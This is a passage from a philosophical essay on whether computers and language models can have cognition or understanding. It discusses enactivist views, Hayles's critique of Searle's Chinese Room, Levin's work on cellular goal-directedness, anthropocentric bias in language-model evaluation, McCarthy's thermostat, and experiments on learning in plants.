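Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a detailed version of this argument to language models. Their subject is agency, and they take it to have three conditions: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It has individuality because it produces its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has normativity because this way of existing makes sugar good for it and poisons bad. It has interactional asymmetry because it is the source of its own movement towards the sugar. A hospital patient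 also benefits from a nurse's care, but the patient isn't the one acting.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT lacks individuality because people build and maintain it, and it isn't clear whether "it" refers to the weights, the text they process or the chips. ChatGPT lacks normativity because it isn't at risk if it does badly, and its training goal came from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about interactional asymmetry. A model needs a prompt to start, but it then feeds its own output back in as input, and software that lets it plan and use tools can make it more of a source of its own actions.

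Enactivists also argue that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. But many newer models check their work and correct themselves partway through an answer. Enactivists can therefore no longer cite a lack of self-correction as evidence that mistakes don't matter to the model, although self-correction doesn't show that they do.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the argument to robots. It allows that a body with sensors and limbs could in principle connect words with things, but holds that robots lack the vulnerability of living bodies, which exist only as long as energy and materials keep flowing through them. A robot can sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and still work afterwards. The paper also claims that when a language model writes "that makes me feel anxious", nothing has changed in its internal functioning. This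 is too strong, since upsetting words in a conversation do change the model's internal activity, and therefore its later answers, although they don't put the model in danger.

The premise that things can be good or bad only for a system that must act to stay in existence is hard to defend. People care about chess problems that have no bearing on their survival, and hunger strikers act against it. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that habits can also form a self-sustaining network, so a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is maintaining an identity as a philosopher, not a metabolism. But if habits can give rise to norms, it is less obvious that an artificial system could never have norms. A model with fixed weights doesn't maintain its habits by using them, but one that kept learning from what it did might.

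The claim that no computer has to act to keep existing may not remain true either. Suppose a program earns money online to pay for its own server, and the hosting company deletes it if it misses a payment. Enactivists would probably object that the program still doesn't produce its own parts. They would then have to explain why that matters if the program already has to act to survive.

Enactivists also disagree among themselves about language models. According to *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, embodied and enactive theories had long implied that competent language was impossible without sense-making, the meaningful perspective of a living being. Language models are competent with language, so either they are sense-makers or competence doesn't require sense-making. The paper proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, because separating competence from sense-making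 would weaken the claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience.

The separation of language from life may weaken enactivism less than it seems to. Aeroplanes fly without muscles, but birds still need muscles to fly. Similarly, people's use of language could depend on their being alive, even if a machine trained on their writing can use language without being alive. Enactivists would, however, have to stop using the failures of older AI systems as evidence for their theory.

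Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, are more sceptical about the competence itself. They argue that claims about it wrongly assume both that a natural language is a complete thing that a model can capture and that the data can be complete. Written text does leave out tone of voice and gesture, but people understand letters without either.

### Hayles's charge of biologism

Hayles admires Deacon's account of how signs arose, but she objects to the assumption that all cognition requires whatever was necessary for it to arise in nature. She calls this assumption biologism. The first cognizers had to organise and maintain themselves because nobody else could do it for them. When computers appeared, people already existed to build constraints into the logic gates and provide electricity, repairs and purposes. She thinks evolution now continues through this partnership, and that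 insisting a cognizer be autonomous is arbitrary.

Hayles is right that the way something arose may not be the only way to have it. Much early money was made of metal, but most money today exists only as bank records, so money doesn't have to be metal. It has always needed people who accept it, though. Deacon thinks cognition needs self-maintenance as money needs acceptance, because without self-maintenance there is nobody for whom things can go well or badly. Neither the history of evolution nor the later success of computers settles whether he is right.

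Hayles also attacks Deacon's claim that a completed computation only physically rearranges matter and energy in the device. She estimates that doing computers' cognitive work without them would arguably take the full-time labour of all 7.4 billion people then alive. Deacon's claim is badly put, since a computation's result can ground an aircraft or send an ambulance to the right house. But cranes also do work that would otherwise take a great many people, so the amount of labour saved doesn't show that the results mean anything to the computer.

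In her essay on language models, Hayles accepts that the models are not autopoietic but argues that they belong to the lineage of life. She cites Sara Walker, who defines life as all objects that can only be produced through evolution and selection. By this definition, language models belong to the lineage because humans, who evolved, made them. Teaspoons belong to it for the same reason, so belonging is no evidence of cognition.

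Hayles's point about symbiosis is more useful, because something can depend on others and still be a cognizer. A newborn baby depends on other people for nearly everything, but its hunger is its own. On Hayles's account, by contrast, people supply the computer's purposes as well as its electricity.

### The computer or the pair

Hayles complains that Deacon expects an autonomous entity to do the work "rather than a human-technical dyad". If this pair is the cognizer, Deacon has little reason to disagree, since it includes a living person. Dror and Harnad could say the same of someone with a notebook. But Hayles set out to show that computers are cognizers, and showing that a person with a computer is a cognizer isn't enough to establish that.

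Others have argued directly for treating the user and the model as a pair. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which draws on enactivism, holds that users bring aims to a conversation and models bring patterns absorbed from culture. It attributes any point of view an answer seems to express to the interaction, not to a subject inside the model. Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a library that talks, but they also think using it can produce what they call "midtended" agency. A writer whose chatbot suggests the next sentence may form an intention partly because of the suggestion, whereas someone with a hammer has already decided what to do with it.

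It is harder to credit the pair when the human partner is absent. The designers of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, did not choose its moves or teach it any strategies, and they could have slept through much of the time it spent playing against itself. It would be odd to say that they and the program discovered a strategy together while they slept. By Hayles's definition, the program is the cognizer because it selected among moves and could select badly. Still, only the designers cared whether it won. Her reply therefore succeeds if her definition of cognition is right, but it gives an enactivist no reason to think that anything matters to the program.

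### Levin's cells and machines

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, also starts from the abilities of cells, but he doesn't think cognition is limited to living things. He and his colleagues have made small moving bodies called xenobots out of frog skin cells. In a frog, tiny hairs on these cells spread mucus over the skin, but in a xenobot the hairs propel it through liquid. Some xenobots can find their way down a curved tube.

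Levin's laboratory has also altered electrical patterns in frog embryos to make eyes grow on their bellies. According to *Goals Go All the Way Down* (2025), an account of a conversation between Levin and Deacon, the altered cells sometimes recruit their neighbours to help build the eye, but sometimes the neighbours resist and the belly develops normally. Levin sees this as goal-directed problem solving, although no brain directs it.

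Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose identifying cognition by how efficiently living systems search huge numbers of possibilities. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, also includes artificial and hybrid systems and treats cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. A computer can meet this definition much more easily than any enactivist one, because the information doesn't have to matter to the system.

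Levin objects to drawing a boundary between living things and machines. In his March 2025 essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he complains that people who insist on one rarely say whether they mean twentieth-century machines, present ones or anything engineers might ever build. Deacon avoids this objection because he and Koutroufinis refer explicitly to computers built or conceived so far. Levin also argues that a sharp boundary creates insoluble problems about cyborgs and other combinations of natural and engineered parts.

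Most distinctions hold despite borderline cases, as day differs from night despite dusk. Such cases are a bigger problem for Deacon, who holds that there are no intermediate stages between his three kinds of dynamics. He can handle the easy ones by looking at the parts. A woman with a pacemaker, for example, is a living organism with a machine inside her. But if engineers gradually replaced a cell's parts with artificial ones, he would have to say either that it stopped being teleodynamic at a particular step or that it never did.

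Levin, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, suggests that people seem driven to separate themselves, or at best living things, from "mere machines". That may be true of many people, but it isn't an objection to Deacon's reasons for limiting cognition to living things.

Levin himself tests what a system can do. He points out that surgeons and psychoanalysts are both right in how they treat the same person, the orthopaedic surgeon as a machine and the psychoanalyst as an agent looking for meaning. He thinks both approaches can be useful for living and non-living systems, and that only experiments can show what a given system can do. In an interview with Thought Economics, he said that researchers who apply the concepts of behavioural science widely find matches both in things people call alive and in things people don't.

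In a conversation with Deacon, Levin argued that any system that can make errors already has norms, and that even models of simple gene networks can learn. Deacon asked who benefited. An experiment can show that a simulated gene network has learned something, but not that the network is better off for it. In a comment on *Goals Go All the Way Down*, Levin wrote that it is "all about the observer", and that noticing agency in something as simple as a sorting algorithm takes hard work. Deacon's question, however, is about how the system itself fares, and a starving bacterium is badly off whether or not anyone notices.

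Some of Levin's own work gives Deacon a little support. As Hayles describes it, Levin and Chris Fields argue that a bacterium spends energy on every distinction it makes in its surroundings, so it detects only the differences it can act on. A computer also uses energy for every operation, but people supply that energy, and the computer is no worse off if the operation is useless.

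## Whether the Chinese Room is anthropocentric

Searle compares computers with a man, whereas Deacon and the enactivists compare them with bacteria and so can hardly be accused of measuring cognition by human standards. In 2018 Hayles called Searle's thought experiment "obviously anthropocentric", because it surrounds a sophisticated cognizer, the man, with "dumb" objects and reduces him to their level. In an earlier essay for the National Humanities Center, she also argued that Searle measures understanding by human consciousness, looks for it only in an individual, and uses Chinese to stand for the unintelligible.

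Someone could accept any of these complaints and reject the rest. A complaint damages the narrow argument only if it casts doubt on what strong AI implies or on Searle's claim that he could run the program without understanding Chinese; otherwise, it is only about how he tells the story.

### A capable man in a dull job

The version of the story that Hayles discusses puts "you", the reader, in a locked room with baskets of symbols. In her National Humanities Center essay, Hayles calls this an "act of literary violence" because it reduces the reader's understanding to a rote mechanical task. Searle then equates the reduced person with a computer, which makes the computer look like a very inadequate person. Geof Winthrop-Young restated the complaint in a comment on the essay, saying that Searle tries to show that people aren't computers by staging a scene in which a person acts like one.

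That is a fair description of the scene, but Searle had a reason for staging it. He put a man into the system because a man has intentionality, so we should be able to see whether the program gives him any additional intentionality. We can ask the man whether he has begun to understand Chinese, which we can't do with a chip. He also has advantages over the chip, since he already speaks English and would recognise a hamburger.

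Supporters of strong AI can't object that the man isn't allowed to use his other abilities, because they claim that running the program is enough for understanding. Suppose a company claims that anyone who follows its knitting pattern will end up with a jumper. A good way to test this is to give the pattern to an expert and forbid her to improvise. If she ends up with a tangle, the company can't complain that the test suppressed her talents, because it said the pattern was enough.

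Hayles also doubts that a real person would remain so ignorant, because given enough time he would probably start to associate symbols with one another and work out which ones behave like nouns and which like verbs. Perhaps he would, but out of curiosity, not because the program told him to. A typist may pick up some law from copying contracts, but that doesn't show that copying contracts amounts to understanding them.

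This complaint is therefore mainly about imagery, though the imagery can mislead. Searle wrote that a computer has "nothing more than I have" in the Chinese case. That is true of what the program provides, but a real computer may also have a camera, or be fast enough to answer in time. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, made a more useful criticism. She pointed out that the man is a conscious agent and a processor isn't, so the story encourages readers to take one component's point of view and overlook the larger system.

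### Whose standard of understanding

Hayles thinks Searle assumes that words such as "know" and "understand" must refer to self-aware consciousness, or at least to embodied thought like a human's. John Johnston, commenting on her essay, said that Searle had substituted understanding for intelligent behaviour without saying so.

But Searle took the human standard from his opponents. AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition. Searle liked how straightforward this claim was and said it was the sort he would consider. Comparing computers with humans to test it is no more prejudiced than comparing a synthetic fabric with silk when a company advertises it as silk.

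Other people made weaker claims about computers. In 1978 Schank explained that when he said SAM, his group's program, understood stories, he meant that it could create a linked causal chain of "conceptualizations" representing what had happened. The ignorance of Chinese of the man in the room has no bearing on whether SAM could do that, or on whether a computer is a cognizer by Hayles's definition, which doesn't require a mind. By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schank held that no computer can understand "when you tell it something". The complaint about standards therefore doesn't undermine the narrow argument, but it does limit which claims that argument can refute.

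The charge of anthropocentrism could be stronger if the only evidence that the man doesn't understand Chinese were his own conscious experience. Searle wrote that it seemed "quite obvious" to him that he would understand nothing. The philosopher Larry Hauser accused him of reasoning like Descartes, who inferred that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. Seeming not to understand is different from not understanding. People learn some patterns without being able to report them, so perhaps the man understands Chinese unconsciously.

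The man's behaviour suggests that he doesn't understand Chinese even unconsciously. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. The man consults his rules and passes out a fluent reply, thanking the writer and promising to leave at once, but he stays where he is. Anyone who thinks he understands Chinese unconsciously has to explain why that understanding never affects anything he does except copying symbols. So the premise that he could run the program without understanding Chinese doesn't depend on defining understanding as conscious, although the example doesn't show whether a larger system understands.

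Searle attributed minds to apes, monkeys and dogs as well as human beings, and he allowed that Martians might have them too. He limited minds to whatever has the causal powers of brains.

Searle's account of how people recognise minds is more human-centred. He gave two reasons for attributing intentionality to a dog: nobody can make sense of its behaviour otherwise, and it is visibly made of similar stuff to people, with eyes and a nose. An alien without a recognisable face would do badly by this standard, even if it had exactly the causal powers that intentionality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that it might be risky to offend visiting extraterrestrials by refusing to say they "understand" until after a post-mortem.

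The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, once they discover that human heads are full of meat. Searle could say that the aliens are wrong about which materials have the powers needed for thought. But since he never identified those powers, he couldn't say what the aliens had overlooked.

### One knower or several

Hayles thinks Searle and the supporters of strong AI made the same mistake of taking a single person thinking as their model. She suggests this is why writing about strong AI is full of computers that compete with people or replace them. Searle also treats the processor as if it were the whole computer, leaving out the memory, the stored data and the user interface.

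This objection affects the argument directly, unlike the complaint about the man's dull job. If strong AI attributes understanding to the whole system, as the systems reply does, then the man's ignorance isn't enough to refute it. Current technology raises the same choice between the part and the whole. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model, one that can act as well as write, as a model plus a "harness", the code that constructs its prompts, calls other software and keeps track of the task. If such a system books a flight, someone who asks only whether the model knows how to book flights may be asking about the wrong thing.

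The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which the man works inside a giant robot. The robot smashes much of Tokyo while he follows the instructions in his notebooks, unaware of what is happening outside. He isn't guilty of homicide, because he isn't the agent who did it. His innocence doesn't show that the robot is the guilty agent, however. An earthquake can also destroy a city without anybody being guilty, and Searle would say that the robot is just moving according to its wiring and program.

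Groups can know things that none of their members know. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, may know how to build an airliner although no single employee does. But one employee understands the wings and another the brakes, whereas nothing in the Chinese Room understands any Chinese. Ordinary examples of collective knowledge therefore help Hayles less than they first appear to.

Hayles's argument requires understanding to emerge from parts that have none, as it does in a brain. Nathan Brown, who also commented on her National Humanities Center essay, noted that people have applied the concept of emergence to ecosystems, free will and even business models, and he wondered how specific it was. Hayles is right that Searle can't rule out a collective knower by interviewing one member. But to show that the room is a collective knower, she would have to say what kind of organisation produces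 understanding and why the room has it.

### Why Chinese

Hayles calls the role of Chinese in the story "Orientalist", a term for Western portrayals of Asia as exotic and impenetrable. She asks why Searle didn't choose French, Swedish or Thai. She acknowledges that one reason is practical. Chinese has no alphabet and isn't related to English, so an English speaker can't guess at meanings from familiar words. In French, an English speaker would recognize the word "hamburger".

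But she thinks the choice also makes readers too willing to accept Searle's conclusion. If Chinese seems completely alien, readers can easily believe that no amount of handling its symbols could even hint at what they mean. One commenter thought Searle sounded culturally narrow and "very Cold-War", and another asked why he hadn't used Martian.

Searle said that Schank's computer understood no stories "whether in Chinese, English, or whatever". His argument doesn't depend on Chinese. If we replaced each word of the hamburger story in English with a number from a secret list, and rewrote the rules to refer to the numbers, a man who spoke only English could answer questions about the story without realising that it was about a restaurant, or even that it was a story. If he cracked the code, it would be because he already knew English.

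So this complaint affects only the imagery. Whether processing symbols could ever produce meaning is the same question for Chinese, Swedish or a list of numbers. The complaint may still be a good reason to tell the story differently. A reader who knows Chinese has to substitute another language before the example works, and phrases such as "squiggle-squiggle" make the ignorance of the man in the room sound like a feature of the writing.

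### Machines without a lone human

If the Chinese Room is persuasive only because it contains a solitary human, versions without one should be less persuasive. We can test this with several such versions, some of which are older than Searle's.

In 1961 a Soviet magazine published "The Game", a story by Anatoly Mickevich under the pseudonym A. Dneprov. According to hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018), Mickevich had graduated in physics and worked in military intelligence. In the story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking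 is not thinking.

Mickevich reached much the same conclusion as Searle without using a lone human or Chinese. But his version still involves people, and readers can imagine asking each student whether they understood the sentence. It is also open to the systems reply, since it shows that no individual student did the translating but leaves open whether the stadium as a whole did.

Some philosophers used crowds to test functionalist theories of pain. In 1974 Lawrence Davis described a giant robot controlled by offices full of people, connected by telephone lines. Their work meets every condition that a functionalist theory sets for pain, so the theory implies that the robot is in pain. In 1978 Ned Block imagined giving every citizen of China a list of telephone numbers. On a chosen day, certain citizens start calling the people on their lists, and everyone whose phone rings does the same.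 They don't need to say anything, as long as the pattern of calls matches the pattern of neurons firing in someone who is in pain.

Many people find it absurd that China could be in pain while everyone in it felt fine. That reaction doesn't depend on a solitary human, but it is about feeling, so someone could deny that the nation is in pain and still accept that it could do arithmetic or follow a story. Block presumably chose China for its population, but a story that uses a billion Chinese people as interchangeable parts is at least as open to Hayles's complaint about imagery as Searle's is.

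In other versions, no people do the work. The visitor to Leibniz's mill only looks at the parts pushing on one another. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described Olympia, an arrangement of buckets that carries out a computer's steps by transferring water. He used it to argue against the claim that running a program could make such a machine conscious. But he also thought Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds in the Chinese Room. So one can doubt that buckets could be conscious without accepting Searle's argument about understanding.

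Searle also mentioned the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's detailed account of how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle said that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes were "the wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality.

Many people will still share that intuition once the human is removed, but the evidence for it is weaker. The man can say that he doesn't understand, and he can fail to leave a burning building. Nobody can report what it is like to be a pile of stones, and people just judge that it doesn't look like a thinker. Calling it the wrong kind of stuff restates this judgement without supporting it. The man in the room, whom Hayles regards as a source of bias, is Searle's best evidence. Without him, the argument relies more on people's expectations about what a mind looks like.

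Those expectations may include speed. Daniel Dennett argued that a creature too slow to respond to its surroundings isn't intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. Pinker thought Searle had slowed the computations so much that people no longer recognise understanding in them. Maudlin denied that slowness mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia supports him by arguing that if extraterrestrials processed information a thousand times faster than people do, this would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. If Olympia seems stupid only because she would take centuries to answer, people are judging her by the speed of human thought.

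### Human standards in tests of machines

Turing's test was partly an attempt to avoid prejudice. The judge and the machine communicate in writing, so the judge can't be influenced by what the machine is made of. But the machine still has to pass for a person. A machine that understood every question would fail if it truthfully said that it had never eaten breakfast. Turing proposed passing the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, so failing it doesn't prove that a machine lacks intelligence.

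Similar problems arise in tests of language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) write in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that anthropocentric bias involves judging models by human standards without adequate justification, and refusing to consider that real competence might differ from the human kind. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which a model may have even if it performs badly on a particular test.

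One form of the bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the ability being tested. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.

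Sometimes a model needs more computation to reach the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks into jars. In the sentence, the writer had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what it was. After a few internal steps, its top answer was "jars", but after more steps it was "glow sticks", the correct answer, so a test that stopped the model early would have underestimated its ability.

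Such excuses can go too far. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at puzzles about strings of letters when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles required counting, which the models were bad at. This may be right, but a determined defender could find an excuse for any failure, so the excuse needs its own evidence, such as an improvement when the model gets help only with counting.

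The other form of the bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is denying that a model is competent because it doesn't work the way people do. A model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at it, even if no human had ever added that way. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would not be, since it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

Neither form of the bias explains Searle's verdict on the room. The man makes no mistakes, so there are no failures to excuse. Searle isn't objecting to a nonhuman method either, since he denies understanding even to a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron.

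Searle's real disagreement with Millière and Rathkopf is over whether a system's material matters. They recommend describing abilities at the level of algorithms, regardless of what runs the algorithm. Otherwise, they argue, a silicon computer could lack human abilities by definition, whatever experiments showed. This is sensible for addition. But Searle reached the conclusion that a program isn't enough for understanding without defining understanding as biological, and to consider only the algorithm is to assume he is wrong.

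They also consider the objection that humans are the right yardstick, since language models learn from human writing and only humans are indisputable examples of thinkers who use language. They reply that researchers can start by looking for human abilities without requiring them, just as astronomers can start by looking for planets like Earth without concluding that Jupiter isn't a planet.

### The opposite mistake

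Anthropomorphism is the mistake of attributing human traits to things that lack them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review several warnings about it. Melanie Mitchell has pointed out that describing language models as minds affects how people use them and how governments regulate them. Adriana Placani argues that anthropomorphism exaggerates what AI can do and distorts moral judgements about it. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* recommended editing anthropomorphic language out of papers.

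Keller and Eisenmann agree that researchers should choose their words carefully, but they think many critics rely on two false assumptions. The first is that a simple training goal can produce only simple processing. Evolution also selects for something simple, roughly survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The second is that a system either has a cognitive ability at the human level or lacks it, so that a few failures prove its absence. These are good replies to people who argue from how models are trained or from the mistakes they make, but they don't answer Searle, because he used neither argument.

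Hayles sometimes uses human terms too freely. In her National Humanities Center essay, she writes that the rule book "knows" which symbols match and the basket "knows" which ones are coming in. In 2018 she attributed beliefs, desires and intentions to a poem generator. She took that list from philosophers who use it to decide what counts as an agent. They drew it up with people in mind, so it is an odd choice for a critic of anthropocentrism. Attributing desires to the generator is also hard to reconcile with her later view that language models, which are far more sophisticated, have none.

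One way to tell whether such language is justified is to try doing without it. Hayles could have said that the incoming symbols are in the basket, rather than that the basket knows which symbols are coming in, without losing any meaning. But saying that the spacecraft docking system she discussed in 2019 knows where the satellite is summarises a great deal about what the system will do next, and it is hard to describe the same abilities without mentioning the satellite. Her language is therefore anthropomorphic about the basket but much easier to defend for the docking system, although it doesn't follow that the system knows anything in Searle's sense.

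Some of her commenters suspected that she hadn't escaped the human point of view. Davin Heckman argued that even a machine that runs by itself works for people rather than for itself, and that people can break out of an anthropocentric worldview only figuratively. Winthrop-Young asked whether her extended system was still modelled on a brain, with the room in place of the skull. The question was reasonable, because her essay began with a man in a room and then added the room's contents to the system. Her later work is less open to it because it begins with organisms that have no brain.

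## Where a spectrum of cognition begins, and whether it is one scale

Anyone who says cognition comes in degrees should be able to say what has the least of it. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the thermostat as an extreme case of a machine with beliefs. Searle attacked the proposal in 1980, long before Hayles wrote about a spectrum of cognition.

### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. It also doesn't understand the concept of "too cold",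 because those words are in our language, not the thermostat's.

McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he partly meant the example as a provocation. A more practical example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it doesn't run somebody's job, perhaps it "believes" that the user's quota has run out, or that the job has only just run. A technician can often test these guesses with very little knowledge of the code.

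Searle complained that this put minds everywhere. He asked readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a thermostat, "that hunk of metal on the wall", to have real beliefs, the kind that can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He said he was asserting this without argument.

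In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that he had never said telephones and light switches have beliefs. He ascribed beliefs to a system only when doing so was the best way to express what somebody knows about it. In the earlier paper, he had also preferred the most economical description, which gives stones no beliefs, and he thought it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. But he held that an adult can properly tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which would be odd to leave out of a number system even though nobody needs the system to count nothing or a single thing.

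McCarthy was right that his rule doesn't imply that everything has a mind. But the result depends partly on who applies the rule. The child benefits from thinking about the thermostat's beliefs, while an engineer with the wiring diagram for the same thermostat does not. Searle wanted a distinction that lies in the systems themselves, which McCarthy's rule doesn't provide. McCarthy thought it was perhaps never logically necessary to ascribe mental qualities even to people.

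McCarthy also considered mental qualities separately instead of treating mind as one concept. He wrote that the machines of his time had "rather varied little minds", so he asked whether a machine has beliefs, beliefs about its beliefs, or wants as separate questions. Searle's test combines mental qualities, since it requires anything with beliefs to be capable of nervous and dogmatic ones. People can have such beliefs, but it isn't obvious that everything with beliefs must be able to.

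### A boundary that moved

Unlike McCarthy, Hayles wants a boundary that doesn't depend on who finds a particular description of a system useful, but her criteria for it have changed. In her 2009 National Humanities Center essay, cognition required only a flow of information, embodied processes that interpret it, and a supporting context. In her 2019 article, interpretation required at least two options and the possibility of error. Her later SIRAL criteria also require flexible responses, anticipation and learning. She intends them to separate cognition from adaptations, which she describes as inflexible automatic responses, and to exclude devices that work only by automatic feedback, such as a simple thermostat.

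The three tests give different results for six cases. Hayles accepted the door slot of the Chinese Room in 2009, used a bacterium as an example of possible error in 2019, and later applied SIRAL to the frog and to language models. The other entries apply her tests to cases she did not judge in those terms.

| Case | 2009 test | 2019 test | SIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door slot | Passes | Fails: it has no options | Fails |
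| Thermostat | Passes | Unclear: a candle can fool it, but its response is automatic | Fails |
| "Taroko Gorge", the poem generator | Passes | Unclear: it has many options, but none is wrong | Fails: it doesn't learn |
| Bacterium | Passes | Passes: it can mistake a poison for food | Unclear: its apparent learning may take generations |
| Pflüger's brainless frog | Passes | Probably passes: it can use either leg and could miss | Fails: it showed no anticipation or learning |
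| Language model with fixed weights | Passes | Passes: it can choose a wrong answer | Passes if past training counts as learning |

The 2019 test is hard to apply to the thermostat. Hayles discounted the errors of logic gates because outside interference causes them, and the candle is outside interference too. But so is a bird's pretence of a broken wing, and she counted the predator's mistake about it as a wrong interpretation. The predator can respond in many more ways than the thermostat, but that is a difference in flexibility, which only SIRAL tests.

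A system shows flexibility when it changes its response to suit the circumstances, as when a language model changes its answer because a user has mentioned an allergy. Random variation is not a sign of flexibility, either in a language model or in "Taroko Gorge".

By that test, the brainless frog's switch to its other leg was flexible too, which leaves anticipation and learning as Hayles's reasons for excluding it. The frog doesn't seem to have had much chance to show either in the experiment as she describes it. Pflüger would have needed, for example, to give the same warning before each dose of acid and see whether the frog began to move early. It is safer to say that nobody has shown that the frog meets the criteria.

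SIRAL also fits awkwardly with the idea of a spectrum. On Hayles's account, the frog senses, interprets and responds, while the door slot does none of these except in the loosest sense. Yet neither's behaviour counts as cognitive, because it doesn't meet all five criteria. So cognition can come in degrees only once all five are met.

### Whose learning counts

Experiments on bacteria show why it matters when learning happens. Hayles describes work on *E. coli* by Yitzhak Pilpel's team at the Weizmann Institute. The researchers gave the bacteria two sugars, lactose and then maltose. After several generations, the bacteria switched on their maltose genes as soon as they detected lactose. When maltose came first, they didn't switch on the lactose genes. When the researchers stopped supplying maltose after lactose for several generations, the early response disappeared.

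The team also studied wine yeast, whose surroundings heat up as fermentation goes on. At the first sign of warmth, the yeast activated genes that help it cope with higher temperatures and the stresses that follow.

These results resemble Pavlov's, whose dogs salivated at a signal that food was coming. But a dog forms the association during its own life, whereas the population of microbes changed over generations. An individual bacterium could inherit the response without having encountered the two sugars in order. Hayles accepts that the response is therefore an adaptation rather than fully cognitive behaviour. Yet in the same essay she cites evidence that even one-celled organisms are minimally cognitive. To include bacteria under SIRAL, she needs either an example of a single bacterium learning or a definition of learning that counts changes across generations.

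A similar question arises for a language model with fixed weights. If the model in training and the model in use are one system, then it has learned, even though it no longer does. Hayles mentions Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who could no longer form new memories. He could still use what he had learned before his illness, and it would be absurd to say that he had stopped being a cognizer.

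But someone could treat each running copy as a new individual that inherits its weights, much as a bacterium inherits its genes. The copy would then have learned nothing before its first conversation. On this view, Hayles can't count the model's training as learning while treating the bacteria's inherited response as mere adaptation. She can reply more simply that the copy itself learns any rule it picks up within a conversation.

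### Plants that may have learned

The evidence about plants concerns individual learning. The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an organism stops responding to something harmless that keeps happening. Gagliano's mimosas, for example, stopped folding their leaves after being dropped repeatedly. As Hayles explains, folded leaves catch less light, so the team predicted that plants kept in low light, where folding would do the most harm, would learn faster and remember longer. The results matched the prediction. Exhaustion could explain why a plant stops folding its leaves after many drops, but it doesn't explain well why the plant still doesn't fold them when dropped a month later.

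Associative learning is more demanding because the organism has to connect two events. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tested it in pea seedlings, each growing up a dark tube that split into two arms like a Y. The experiment worked as follows:

1. For three days, each seedling had three training sessions a day. A small fan blew for an hour before a blue light came on, and the two overlapped for half an hour.
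2. For one group, the fan and light were on the same arm. For the other, they were on opposite arms. The light changed sides during training, so no one arm was always right.
3. On the fourth day, some seedlings from each group got only the fan, positioned to predict light in the arm where it had not last appeared. The control seedlings got neither fan nor light.
4. The next morning, the researchers recorded which arm each seedling had grown into.

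All 19 control seedlings grew towards where the light had last been. Among the 26 tested with the fan, 62 per cent of the group trained with fan and light together grew towards the fan, and 69 per cent of the other group grew away from it. So most of the tested plants grew towards where the fan's position indicated light would appear, instead of where the light had last been. In a second experiment, the plants learned when training matched their internal daytime, but not when it was out of step.

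The result depends heavily on the control seedlings. The percentages mean that 17 of the 26 tested plants followed the prediction, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The figure is impressive because every control plant did the opposite. But the same result could also occur if the fan merely disrupted the plants' usual growth towards light, so that they grew at random.

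In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more plants and added controls for this kind of disruption. The person who scored the plants had no other part in the experiment and didn't know how each had been trained. Markel compared 61 tested plants with 60 controls in the group that had fan and light together, and 42 with 40 in the other group. Neither comparison showed a significant effect of training.

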